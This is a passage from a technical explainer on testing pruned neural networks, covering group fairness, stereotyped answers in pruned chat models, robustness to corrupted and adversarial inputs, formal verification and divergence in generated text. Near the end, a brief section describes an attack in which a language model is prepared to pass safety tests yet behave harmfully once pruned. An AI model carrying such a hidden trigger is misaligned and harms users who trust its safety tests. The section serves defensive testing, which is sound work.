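In their example, a network with 80% accuracy has recalls of 90% and 70% on two classes. After pruning, accuracy is 60% and the recalls are 70% and 50%. The gap between the recalls is still 20 points, but $B$ goes from ±1/8 to ±1/6, so the gap has grown by a third relative to accuracy. To summarise a whole network, Good and colleagues plot the values of $B$ after pruning against those before and fit a straight line through the origin. A slope above 1 means the original gaps have widened relative to accuracy.

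They trained 30 networks for each combination of design and dataset, then pruned and retrained them. With every method except random pruning, the slope tended to be below 1 at low sparsity and above 1 at high sparsity. Because the slope depends partly on falling accuracy, the spread of recall in points is easier to interpret. These figures are the square roots of the average variances they report for magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10:

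| Network | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

Heavy pruning clearly widens the differences in performance between classes, more so in the smaller network. Light pruning narrows these differences, but by much less, and the pruned networks had also trained for longer than their parents. Good and colleagues argue that moderate pruning has a corrective effect, but testing that would require retraining the parents without removing weights. Chance also pushes the slope below 1, because a class on which the parent happened to do unusually well will tend to do worse after any retraining.

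A slope below 1 doesn't guarantee more equal classes either. Random pruning had slopes below 1 at every sparsity, but at 50% sparsity it increased the spread from 6 points to 39. It replaced the original pattern of strong and weak classes with a much more uneven one.

### Hair colour in photographs of celebrities

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to groups of people. They trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, where blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. In this table, a false positive is a dark-haired person the network classifies as blond, and a false negative is a blond person it misses. The last column converts the paper's relative increases into percentage points.

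| Error and group | Unpruned rate (%) | Relative increase (%) | Increase in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All errors, men | 2.37 | 24.5 | 0.6 |
| All errors, women | 7.15 | 24.7 | 1.8 |
| False positives, men | 0.93 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| False positives, women | 4.12 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| False negatives, men | 62.65 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| False negatives, women | 19.09 | 40.3 | 7.7 |

The paper emphasizes that false positives rose by half among men and by only 6% among women, and links this to the scarcity of blond men in the data. But these false positives are dark-haired men classified as blond, and dark-haired men aren't scarce. The errors that affect blond men are false negatives, which rose less among men than among women, both proportionally and in percentage points. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men, which left less room for an increase. Total errors rose by the same proportion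 for men and women, but by three times as many percentage points for women. Whether pruning was worse for men or women therefore depends on the type of error and on how the increase is measured.

The finding about age holds on both scales. Errors rose by 36% (2.1 points) for older people and by 21% (1.1 points) for younger ones. Among older men, false positives doubled from 1.1% to 2.3%, perhaps because grey hair can look blond. (The table in the paper also has columns for younger and older women, but they repeat the figures for all younger and all older people. They can't be right, because both error rates are lower than the rate for women overall.)

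In later work on the same photographs, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that much sparser networks can avoid added bias. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict 40 attributes at once, such as "big nose" or "wearing necktie", and measured bias amplification. For an attribute $A$ that is more common among men, it is

$$\text{BA} = \frac{\text{men predicted to have } A}{\text{all predicted to have } A} - \frac{\text{men who have } A}{\text{all who have } A}$$

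If 70% of the people with an attribute are men, but men make up 76% of those the network predicts to have it, bias amplification is 0.06. Iofinova and colleagues found no significant increase in bias amplification up to 90% or 95% sparsity, and a marked increase beyond that. Accuracy would not have revealed this increase, because it was 90.4% without pruning and 91.1% at 99.5% sparsity.

In networks trained on a single attribute, by contrast, bias hardly changed with sparsity, but only because it was high from the start. For "oval face", the unpruned single-attribute network had a bias amplification of 0.15 with respect to gender, compared with 0.04 for the unpruned network trained on all 40 attributes.

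Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better results to longer training and to choosing which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole network instead of within each layer. The two studies also measure different things. If a pruned network misses a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women it used to pick out, false negatives rise in both groups but bias amplification stays the same. Low bias amplification therefore doesn't rule out the kind of damage the 2020 study found.

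Part of the added bias arose because pruned networks predicted rare attributes less often. Unpruned networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute about 90% as often as it occurred, and networks at 99.5% sparsity predicted it only 81% as often as it occurred. Resetting each attribute's decision threshold on validation data, without using gender or age, almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%. A team that finds a gap between groups should check the decision threshold before concluding that the network can no longer recognise one of the groups.

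### Why some groups might lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the copy's weights and the parent's. The added loss of group $a$, meaning the rise in its average loss, is approximately

$$R(a) \approx g_a^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H_a \Delta$$

The gradient $g_a$ describes how fast the group's loss changes as each weight changes, and the Hessian $H_a$ describes how the loss curves. For a change of a given size, the added loss can't exceed

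$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + O(\lVert\Delta\rVert^3)$$

where $\lambda(H_a)$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. A group with a larger gradient or a more sharply curved loss has a higher limit.

Group size comes in through the gradient. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient over all examples is zero. If group A has 900 examples and group B has 100, then

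$$0.9\,g_A + 0.1\,g_B = 0, \qquad g_B = -9\,g_A$$

So the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large. Tran and colleagues conclude that this can explain why underrepresented groups often suffer more from pruning.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the minus sign means the two gradients point in opposite directions. To a first approximation, any change that harms one group helps the other. If pruning raises group A's loss by 0.01, the gradient term lowers group B's loss by 0.09. The bound allows the small group's loss to rise nine times as much as the large group's, but it could equally fall nine times as much. It does follow that small groups are more sensitive, and that these effects cancel in the overall training loss ($0.9 \times 0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0$), so an average can hide them.

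With more than two groups, even the link between size and gradient can fail. For example, groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data could have gradients of 3, −5 and 0 along some direction. Weighted by group size, these also add up to zero, but the smallest group has no gradient in that direction. In practice the link often holds. When Tran and colleagues repeated the photographs of men up to 20 times in a training set, the men's gradient fell from above the women's to below it.

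The curvature term gives a better reason to expect harm, because curvature near a minimum is usually upward, so moving the weights in either direction raises the loss. For a network with two classes, let $p$ be its predicted probability for one class and $z$ the score from which it calculates $p$. The bound on curvature is then an average over the group's examples:

$$\lambda(H_a) \le \operatorname{mean}_x\Bigl[\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2 + |p-y|\,\lVert\nabla^2 z\rVert\,\Bigr]$$

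The label $y$ is 0 or 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so examples near the decision boundary can contribute about 25 times as much as those predicted with 99% confidence. The factor $|p-y|$ is larger when the prediction is wrong. Groups for which the parent's predictions are often wrong or close to 0.5 are therefore at greater risk, which agrees with the earlier evidence on small margins.

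Still, a group can have a higher upper bound than another without having a higher actual loss. The steepest direction is one of millions, and pruning may barely move the weights along it. The omitted higher-order terms may also be large after 90% of the weights are removed. Once the pruned copy exists, running both networks on each group's data gives the added loss directly, so the theory is more useful for choosing which groups to watch than for predicting how much their loss will increase.

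### Face images and equalising the losses

Tran and colleagues tested their account on UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs, using a ResNet-18 that classifies ethnicity. "White" was the largest group, with 42% of the photographs, and "Others" the smallest, with 7%. As they removed more weights, accuracy on the largest group held steady and then rose, while accuracy on the smallest dropped sharply. The smallest group also had a larger gradient and lower accuracy before pruning, as the theory suggests.

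However, ethnicity in this experiment was both the way faces were grouped and the label the network had to predict. A pruned network that guesses "White" more often will automatically do better on white faces and worse on all others. The result shows that rare classes lost accuracy, but it doesn't show how pruning would affect minority groups in a task such as unlocking a phone.

The remedy is to train the network under the condition that every group has the same average loss as the whole dataset. During training, a penalty grows whenever a group's loss departs from the average. Tran and colleagues applied this before pruning, after pruning or both. In one test a small network again classified ethnicity, but they compared accuracy across age groups. The gap is the difference between the best and worst group, in points:

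| Sparsity | Accuracy, no remedy (%) | Gap, no remedy | Accuracy, remedy after pruning (%) | Gap, remedy after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 54.6 | 17.9 | 53.8 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5 | 18.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9 | 15.2 | 49.7 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 13.4 | 47.2 | 5.0 |

Without the remedy, the gap between age groups was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The remedy narrowed the gap further at 90%, but overall accuracy fell by 8.7 points. At 70%, the remedy widened the gap slightly. On other networks and datasets, it produced smaller gaps with accuracy comparable to ordinary pruning. No group benefits if the gap shrinks because the best group's accuracy fell, so a report should give each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

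### Stereotypes in pruned language models

Researchers often test language models for social bias with questions that can't be answered from the text provided. Each item in BBQ, a widely used set, pairs a description of a situation involving two people from different groups with a question, such as which of them did something wrong. The possible answers are the person from the stereotyped group, the other person, and "unknown", which is correct when the description doesn't contain the answer.

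Rath and Maliakkal put 12,148 such questions to three chat models and to copies pruned at random, by magnitude or with Wanda, at sparsities from 10% to 70%. The questions were about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each model answered every question five times with some random sampling, giving about 2.4 million answers.

At 50% sparsity with Wanda, stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5% for Gemma-2-9B and went from 14.9% to 14.4% for Phi-3.5-mini. For Mistral-7B they rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, with increases in all five categories, including race and ethnicity (18.1% to 42.7%). Rath and Maliakkal conclude that methods which preserve perplexity are more dangerous because they hide the growth of bias, but at this sparsity the pattern appears in only one of the three models.

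At 70%, all three models gave many more stereotyped answers, but the other answers changed too. The paper reports the stereotyped and "unknown" shares, and the remainder must be answers that name the other group:

| Model | Version | Stereotyped (%) | Other group (%) | Unknown (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Parent | 6.5 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wanda, 70% | 33.2 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
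| Mistral-7B | Parent | 28.2 | 11.3 | 60.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Wanda, 70% | 40.5 | 33.0 | 26.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Parent | 14.9 | 5.3 | 79.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Wanda, 70% | 38.1 | 34.9 | 27.0 |

The pruned Gemma divides its answers almost equally among the three options, as random guessing would. Among answers that name a group, the stereotyped share falls in all three models after pruning: from 92% to 50% for Gemma, from 71% to 55% for Mistral and from 74% to 52% for Phi. The models have mainly lost the ability to answer "don't know", rather than become more inclined to stereotype. That loss is serious in a model that answers questions about people. The rise in perplexity, from 8.9 to 67.7 for Gemma, also gave some warning of it.

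The copy of Mistral at 50% sparsity is different. The share of "unknown" answers fell steadily as sparsity rose, so this copy's share must lie between the parent's 60.5% and the 26.5% at 70% sparsity. It therefore named a group more often than the parent did, and at least 71% of those answers must have been stereotyped, about the same as for the parent.

Rath and Maliakkal also report that, at 70% sparsity, 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased. They count a question as unbiased if none of the parent's five answers was stereotyped, and as newly biased if at least one of the pruned copy's five was. A model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of questions, so the 47% to 59% also mostly reflects guessing. The study lacks a control that draws five more answers from the parent, some of which would be stereotyped by chance.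 Such a control would probably show few newly biased questions, since at 10% sparsity with Wanda only 0.2% to 1.1% of questions changed in this way. The 41% mentioned earlier, for Mistral at 50% sparsity, is far higher than the control would probably show.

Other recent results are mixed. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, tested models on BBQ and on UnQover, a similar set in which "not stated" is the right answer. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer, in percent, after losing one weight in four:

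| Model | Test | Parent | Wanda | SparseGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBQ | 76.4 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UnQover | 30.1 | 42.0 | 35.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | BBQ | 41.6 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | UnQover | 17.4 | 20.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BBQ | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | UnQover | 73.2 | 61.5 | 70.6 |

Pruning made Llama worse on one test and better on the other, while pruning Qwen with Wanda had the reverse effect. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, these pruned models scored within 1.2 points of the original models. A team that ran only one of the three tests could have concluded that pruning increases bias, reduces it or has no effect, depending on the test.

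Proskurina and colleagues also modified SparseGPT to preserve the difference between a layer's outputs for paired sentences, such as the same statement about women and about men. On UnQover, this raised Llama's score to 60.5%, twice the parent's. This improved fairness, but it also moved the model further from the parent than ordinary pruning did.

Bias can also affect whose opinions appear in a model's summaries. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, had three models of 1 to 8 billion weights summarise political tweets and product reviews, and checked whether the summaries represented opposing views in fair proportion. Fairness generally declined as sparsity rose towards 40%, and the pruning method affected fairness more than the calibration text did. Wanda was among the more stable methods here, though it had produced the most stereotyped answers in Mistral. A pruning method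 that is fair on one task therefore may not be fair on another.

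## Testing on altered, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A parent and its pruned copy can agree on almost every photograph in an ordinary test set but disagree on foggy or grainy ones. Retraining fits the surviving weights only to the training data, and one-shot methods match the parent only on their calibration text. For example, the repaired neuron in the first section matched its parent on the calibration tokens but not on a new token.

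Unfamiliar inputs also tend to have smaller margins, so a shift too small to change the label of a clear photograph can change the label of the same photograph with fog added. This is probably why Laya, the text model that had six layers removed, changed far more of its predictions on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

### Reading prune potential and excess error off a curve

Liebenwein and colleagues introduced two measures for this problem. Let $E_s(D)$ be the error rate of the copy at sparsity $s$ on data $D$, with $E_0$ for the parent. The prune potential is the highest sparsity at which the copy's error stays within a margin $\delta$ of the parent's, here half a percentage point:

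$$P(D) = \max\{\,s : E_s(D) - E_0(D) \le \delta\,\}$$

The excess error is the rise in a network's error when the data change from the ordinary kind, $D$, to another kind, $D'$:

$$e_s = E_s(D') - E_s(D)$$

Both can be read off a table or curve of accuracy against sparsity, such as this invented one, in percent:

| Sparsity | Ordinary photographs | Fog | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 92.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
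| 50% | 92.2 | 79.8 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 91.9 | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| 85% | 91.6 | 78.6 | 55.0 |
| 95% | 89.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 |

The prune potential is 85% on ordinary photographs, 70% in fog and 0% in noise, where even the copy at 50% sparsity is 1.1 points less accurate than the parent. The parent's error rises by 32.0 points, from 8.0% on ordinary photographs to 40.0% in noise. The error of the copy at 85% sparsity rises by 36.6 points, from 8.4% to 45.0%. The accuracy curve for ordinary photographs does not show this 4.6-point difference between the two increases.

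Half a point is a narrow margin on difficult data. If 20% of 10,000 noisy images flip between right and wrong, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/10{,}000}$, or 0.45 points, so a copy with no real loss would fail the test about 13% of the time. An engineer who tests many kinds of damage and reports the worst result should expect some failures by chance.

### Corrupted photographs

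CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are standard test sets in which a program has added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to ordinary test photographs, at five levels of severity. Liebenwein and colleagues used the middle level and calculated the prune potential separately for each kind of corruption. These are their results for magnitude pruning of single weights, in percent sparsity:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
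| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet22, CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 24.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most when choosing a sparsity. A network with a potential of 98% on eight corruptions and 0% on two has an average of 78%, but a copy at 78% sparsity would fail on those two. VGG16 had a worst-case potential of zero in all three repetitions, so chance is unlikely to be the main reason. Liebenwein and colleagues describe both the wide ResNet and ResNet101 as having spare capacity even on corrupted data, but for ResNet101 this is true only on average.

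Noise did the most damage. As the researchers added more random noise to the photographs, ResNet20's prune potential quickly fell to zero, even though people could still recognise the pictures easily. The wide ResNet's potential did not fall. The researchers suggest that its wider, shallower design tolerates noise better, but they didn't test this separately. As described earlier, pruned copies under similar noise still resembled their parent more than a separately trained network did. The two results are compatible, since a copy can resemble its parent this closely and still make more mistakes.

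The effect of pruning looks smaller when measured by excess error, because that measure averages over all corruptions. For ResNet20, the pruned copies' excess error was up to 2 points higher than the parent's with weight pruning and 3 points higher with filter pruning. For the wide ResNet and ResNet101, excess error hardly depended on sparsity. The experiment had no control in which the parent was retrained on the same schedule without removing weights. Extra training on clean photographs might itself make a network less tolerant of noise, in which case removing weights would account for only part of the loss.

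Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet with networks pruned during training. This table gives some of their results at 90% sparsity. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the difference in excess error between the pruned and unpruned networks:

| Corruption | Unpruned accuracy (%) | Pruned accuracy (%) | Relative loss (%) | Difference in excess error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
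| None | 76.7 | 72.6 | 5.3 | – |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9 | 36.9 | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| Brightness | 69.5 | 64.1 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 50.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 32.9 | 27.6 | 8.5 |
| Shot noise | 43.8 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 8.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 25.3 | 40.1 | 12.9 |

(The paper's main text attributes the 40% loss to shot noise, but its table gives that figure for impulse noise.)

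Pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to noise, but Hooker and colleagues' results give less support to their conclusion that it does so for corruption in general. On the nine other corruptions in their table, the pruned networks lost between 4.0 and 6.0 points of accuracy, compared with 4.1 on clean photographs. The relative losses look larger mainly because accuracy on corrupted images was already lower before pruning. At 70% sparsity, the difference in excess error was 1.8 to 2.7 points for the three kinds of noise and less than 1 point for every other corruption.

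They also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because networks get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% without pruning to 0.36% at 90% sparsity, a relative loss of 60% but a difference of only about 40 photographs. The share with the right class among the top five predictions fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, which is better evidence of a real decline. Because the unpruned network is nearly always wrong on these photographs, the results provide little evidence about whether a pruned one can replace it.

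### Retraining on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with corrupted photographs in the training data. Each time the program drew a training photograph, it applied one of eight corruptions or none, both when training the parent and when retraining the copies. The test used kinds of corruption that were absent from training. The table compares the resulting prune potentials with those from ordinary training:

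| Network and what was pruned | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst | With corrupted images: average | With corrupted images: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, weights | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 72.6 |
| VGG16, weights | 80.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| ResNet20, filters | 55.3 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 7.1 |
| VGG16, filters | 66.3 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| ResNet56, filters | 64.8 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 67.3 |

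The improvement is large for weight pruning but mixed for filter pruning by size, where two of the three networks shown tolerated less pruning than before, possibly because the new parents had more to learn and so had fewer filters to spare. Prune potential compares a pruned copy with its own parent, so a fall in potential doesn't mean that the copy handles corrupted photographs worse than a pruned copy of an ordinarily trained network.

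The new corruptions were also similar to the old ones. The networks were trained on shot noise, impulse noise and snow, then tested on Gaussian noise and frost. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on corruptions of a different kind.

They draw four guidelines from these results:

- Don't prune if the data may change in unexpected ways during use.
- Prune moderately if you know some of the changes in advance.
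- Prune to the full extent only if you can account for all of them.
- Include altered data in retraining, so that the network tolerates more pruning.

Taken literally, the first guideline would rule out pruning for almost any system that works outdoors. It also doesn't account for what would replace the pruned network. If the full network doesn't fit on the device, the alternative may be a smaller network trained from scratch, which could be even less robust. The other recommendation is more practical. Besides a held-out test set, an engineer should keep back some kinds of altered data and not use them for retraining or for choosing the sparsity. Losses on those kinds give some idea of what an unforeseen change might do.

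### Pruned networks that gain robustness

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that losses like these come from unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on five image classifiers at sparsities from 50% to 95%, using average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C:

| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, relative to unpruned networks |
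| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Prune a finished network once, then train it a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove weights step by step during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, reset the surviving weights to early values, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Train, prune, retrain on the full schedule without resetting weights, repeat | Moderately higher |
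| Edgepopup and biprop | Select weights from a random network instead of training them | Much higher, sometimes with slightly lower ordinary accuracy |

This agrees with the findings of Hooker and colleagues, who used gradual magnitude pruning. It doesn't explain the losses Liebenwein and colleagues found, because their retraining already repeats the full learning-rate schedule, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding.

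The two studies measure success differently, which probably explains some of the conflict. If a pruned copy gains 2 points of accuracy on each of twelve corruptions and loses 4 points on each of three kinds of noise, its average accuracy rises by 0.8 points. Diffenderfer and colleagues would count that as a gain, but the prune potential on the three kinds of noise may still be zero. Network size matters too. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that larger networks could have more weights removed and stay robust, and the wide ResNet in the other study lost almost nothing.

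The baselines also differ. Liebenwein and colleagues compared each copy with its parent, whereas Diffenderfer and colleagues used the average of five separately trained unpruned networks. Under learning-rate rewinding, the pruned networks had trained for much longer than the baseline networks, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training. That explanation works less well for weight rewinding, which resets the weights before each new run. Edgepopup and biprop have no trained parent, so the largest gains in the study aren't evidence about pruning a finished network. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods improve robustness. Applying both measures to the same copies would show how much the two studies really disagree.

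They also added regular wave patterns to test photographs, one spatial frequency at a time, to see which frequencies caused errors. At 80% sparsity, fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised a network's error by up to 10 points at some frequencies, while the rewinding methods lowered it at many of them. An engineer could use this test to find out whether a pruned network is vulnerable to fine grain or to broad changes in shading.

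More recent studies also report gains. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, compressed three image classifiers in 15 ways, using pruning to 50%, quantization, shared weight values and combinations of these. They divided each compressed network's error on a corruption by the original's and averaged the ratios over 15 corruptions, so that 100 means no change:

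$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{E_c^{\text{copy}}}{E_c^{\text{parent}}}$$

On each of two datasets, 69% of the compressed networks scored 100 or lower. Pruning alone had the best average score of all the techniques on CIFAR-10, but it made the small network MobileNetV2 slightly worse, with a score of 105.1.

Those scores reflect ordinary accuracy as well as robustness. The best one, 76.7, belongs to a ResNet-50 compressed by pruning, weight sharing and 8-bit storage. Its error on corrupted photographs fell by 23%, but its error on clean ones fell by about 39%, from 12% to 7.3%. The compressed network had become a better classifier in general, probably because compression involved further training.

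*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes removing up to 12 layers from vision transformers, a newer design. After fine-tuning, two of the pruned models usually matched or beat their unpruned versions on two benchmarks whose test data come from a different setting than the training data. Because these models were fine-tuned, the result may not apply to a model used directly after pruning.

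### Small deliberate changes

Fog and camera noise aren't aimed at a particular network. An attacker can instead search for the change $a$ that raises the network's loss most, while keeping it too small for people to notice:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{\lVert a\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \;\text{loss}(x + a)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ may apply to the overall length of the change ($p = 2$) or to the change in each pixel ($p = \infty$). Researchers call a network adversarially robust if its predictions stay the same under such changes.

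In 2021, Liebenwein and colleagues cited two earlier studies in which pruning preserved or improved adversarial robustness and three in which pruning reduced it.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, still describe the findings as equivocal, but offer an explanation for some of the losses in robustness. For example, suppose two layers each have two neurons, and each neuron reads its own input. The weights are 5 and 5 in the first layer, and 7 and 1 in the second. Both layers have the same sum of squared weights, 50, but the second is easier to prune because its weaker neuron contributes little. The second is also easier to attack, because changing one input by 0.1 can alter its output by 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first.

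A layer that concentrates its strength in a few neurons or directions is generally easier to compress and amplifies certain small changes in its input more. Barsbey and colleagues prove upper bounds on this amplification and confirm the effect in experiments. Training on attacked inputs doesn't remove the effect.

In the example, however, deleting the weaker neuron leaves the largest response at 0.7. The weakness comes from training the network to be easy to prune, so the parent already has it. The theory therefore gives a reason to attack the parent as well as the copy, especially if the parent was trained to be compressible. It doesn't predict that removing neurons from a finished network will make the weakness worse.

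*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) takes the opposite view for networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It argues that removing weights lowers an upper bound on how strongly the network responds to changes in its input. Pruning still tends to reduce ordinary performance somewhat, so the paper defines each pruning method's "sweet spot" as the sparsity with the highest average of normalised ordinary performance and normalised performance under attack.

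For a classifier, a weaker response isn't enough. If the margin in score is $m$ and can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

can alter the prediction. Suppose the parent has $m = 4$ and $L = 20$, so $r = 0.2$. If pruning halves $L$ to 10 but cuts the margin to 1, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.1. A network with all its weights at zero wouldn't respond to attacks at all, but it would be useless. The 2025 work cited by Barsbey and colleagues fits this trade-off, with moderate sparsity improving robustness and excessive sparsity reducing it.

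Some pruning methods are designed to keep networks robust to attacks. They train a robust parent, score the weights by their effect on the loss under attack, use these importance scores to choose which weights to keep, and then fine-tune the pruned copy. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *S2AP* that this choice can be unstable, because small differences in the scores lead to quite different losses. Making the choice more stable improved robustness on several datasets and networks.

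An engineer comparing a parent network with an ordinary pruned copy should run the attack separately against each. Input changes designed to fool the parent may miss the copy's own weak points and make the copy look safer than it is.

### Proving that a prediction won't change

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful one exists. Formal verification tries to prove it, by showing that every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ receives the same prediction:

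$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

In January 2026, Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, did this for small image classifiers. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They then removed 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights and retrained each copy until it reached a fixed accuracy, 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. The verifier had five minutes for each of 100 images per network. This table gives the mean number of images with a proof, and the standard deviation across the ten networks, at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tested for each task:

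| Sparsity | Digits, $\epsilon = 0.006$ | Mars frost, $\epsilon = 0.0003$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 77.3 ± 6.0 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 77.6 ± 7.4 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 50% | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 78.5 ± 3.9 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 81.4 ± 4.2 |

Le and Cao conclude that light pruning helps with digits and heavy pruning helps with frost. The gain for digits is too small to support the first claim. At 50% sparsity it is 2.9 images, with a standard error of about 8 if we treat the two groups as independent. Pairing each copy with its parent might give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports only group averages. The loss at 80% sparsity, about 30 images, is much clearer. For frost, the gain of 4.8 images at 70% sparsity is more than twice its standard error, but it is the largest gain among the eight sparsities, and at the two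 largest values of $\epsilon$ no pruned group did better than the unpruned one.

An image without a proof isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the verifier may have run out of time. Pruning can make proofs easier to find because fewer connections remain, so a higher count of proven images may partly reflect this rather than greater robustness. The distances tested are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 levels, each step between levels is about 0.004. The tests on digits then cover changes of one or two steps per pixel, and those on frost cover less than one step, so no other image stored in that format lies within the distance tested on frost.

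Proofs of this kind could show that parent and copy agree on every possible image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a test image, which no sample of images can show. The two networks must give the same prediction on the test image, and the verifier must prove that neither prediction changes within $\epsilon$. With 81.6 proofs for the parent and 84.5 for the copy on the same 100 images, at least 66 images would have both proofs. Le and Cao didn't compare networks in this way, and the method is so far practical only for very small networks.

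### Models altered before release

The tests above assume that nobody has tampered with the parent. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that an attacker can prepare a language model that passes ordinary quality and safety tests but behaves harmfully after a user prunes it with common tools. They found no complete defence against this attack.

Safety tests of a downloaded parent therefore can't show that a pruned copy is safe. A team should know who produced the parent and whether anyone has changed it since, and should run its safety tests on the exact pruned copy it intends to use. If it later changes the pruning method, the sparsity or the calibration text, it should test the new copy as well.

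## Testing generated text and long reasoning

Most of the tests so far compare one prediction per input. A language model that writes an answer makes hundreds or thousands of predictions, and each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next prediction. A pruned copy can therefore match the original model on nearly every token and still reach a different answer.

Suppose three pens cost 2 euros and the models must find the price of 12. The parent writes "12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8". After "12", the copy gives "×" a slightly higher probability than "÷", so it writes "12 × 2 = 24". Felicio's usual method, which runs the copy over the parent's saved text, would find only one changed token out of 11. It puts the parent's "÷" back, and the copy's later predictions all match the parent's text, so the method can't show what the copy would write after a changed token.

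If every token has the same independent chance $p$ of changing, then

$$\Pr[\text{first } n \text{ tokens match}] = (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$, the two texts are identical for 100 tokens in 37% of cases, but for 1,000 tokens in only about 1 case in 23,000. In practice, changes cluster where margins are small, which makes long texts match more often than these figures suggest. Many changes are also harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

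*Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) introduces two measures for compressed models, the position of the first token at which the texts differ and the share of tokens that differ. It finds that perplexity misses small early changes. Neither token measure shows whether the final answer changed, so an engineer should also let the pruned and unpruned models generate text freely and compare their answers, the lengths of their outputs and whether they finished. Running the unpruned model twice shows how much each measure varies without pruning.

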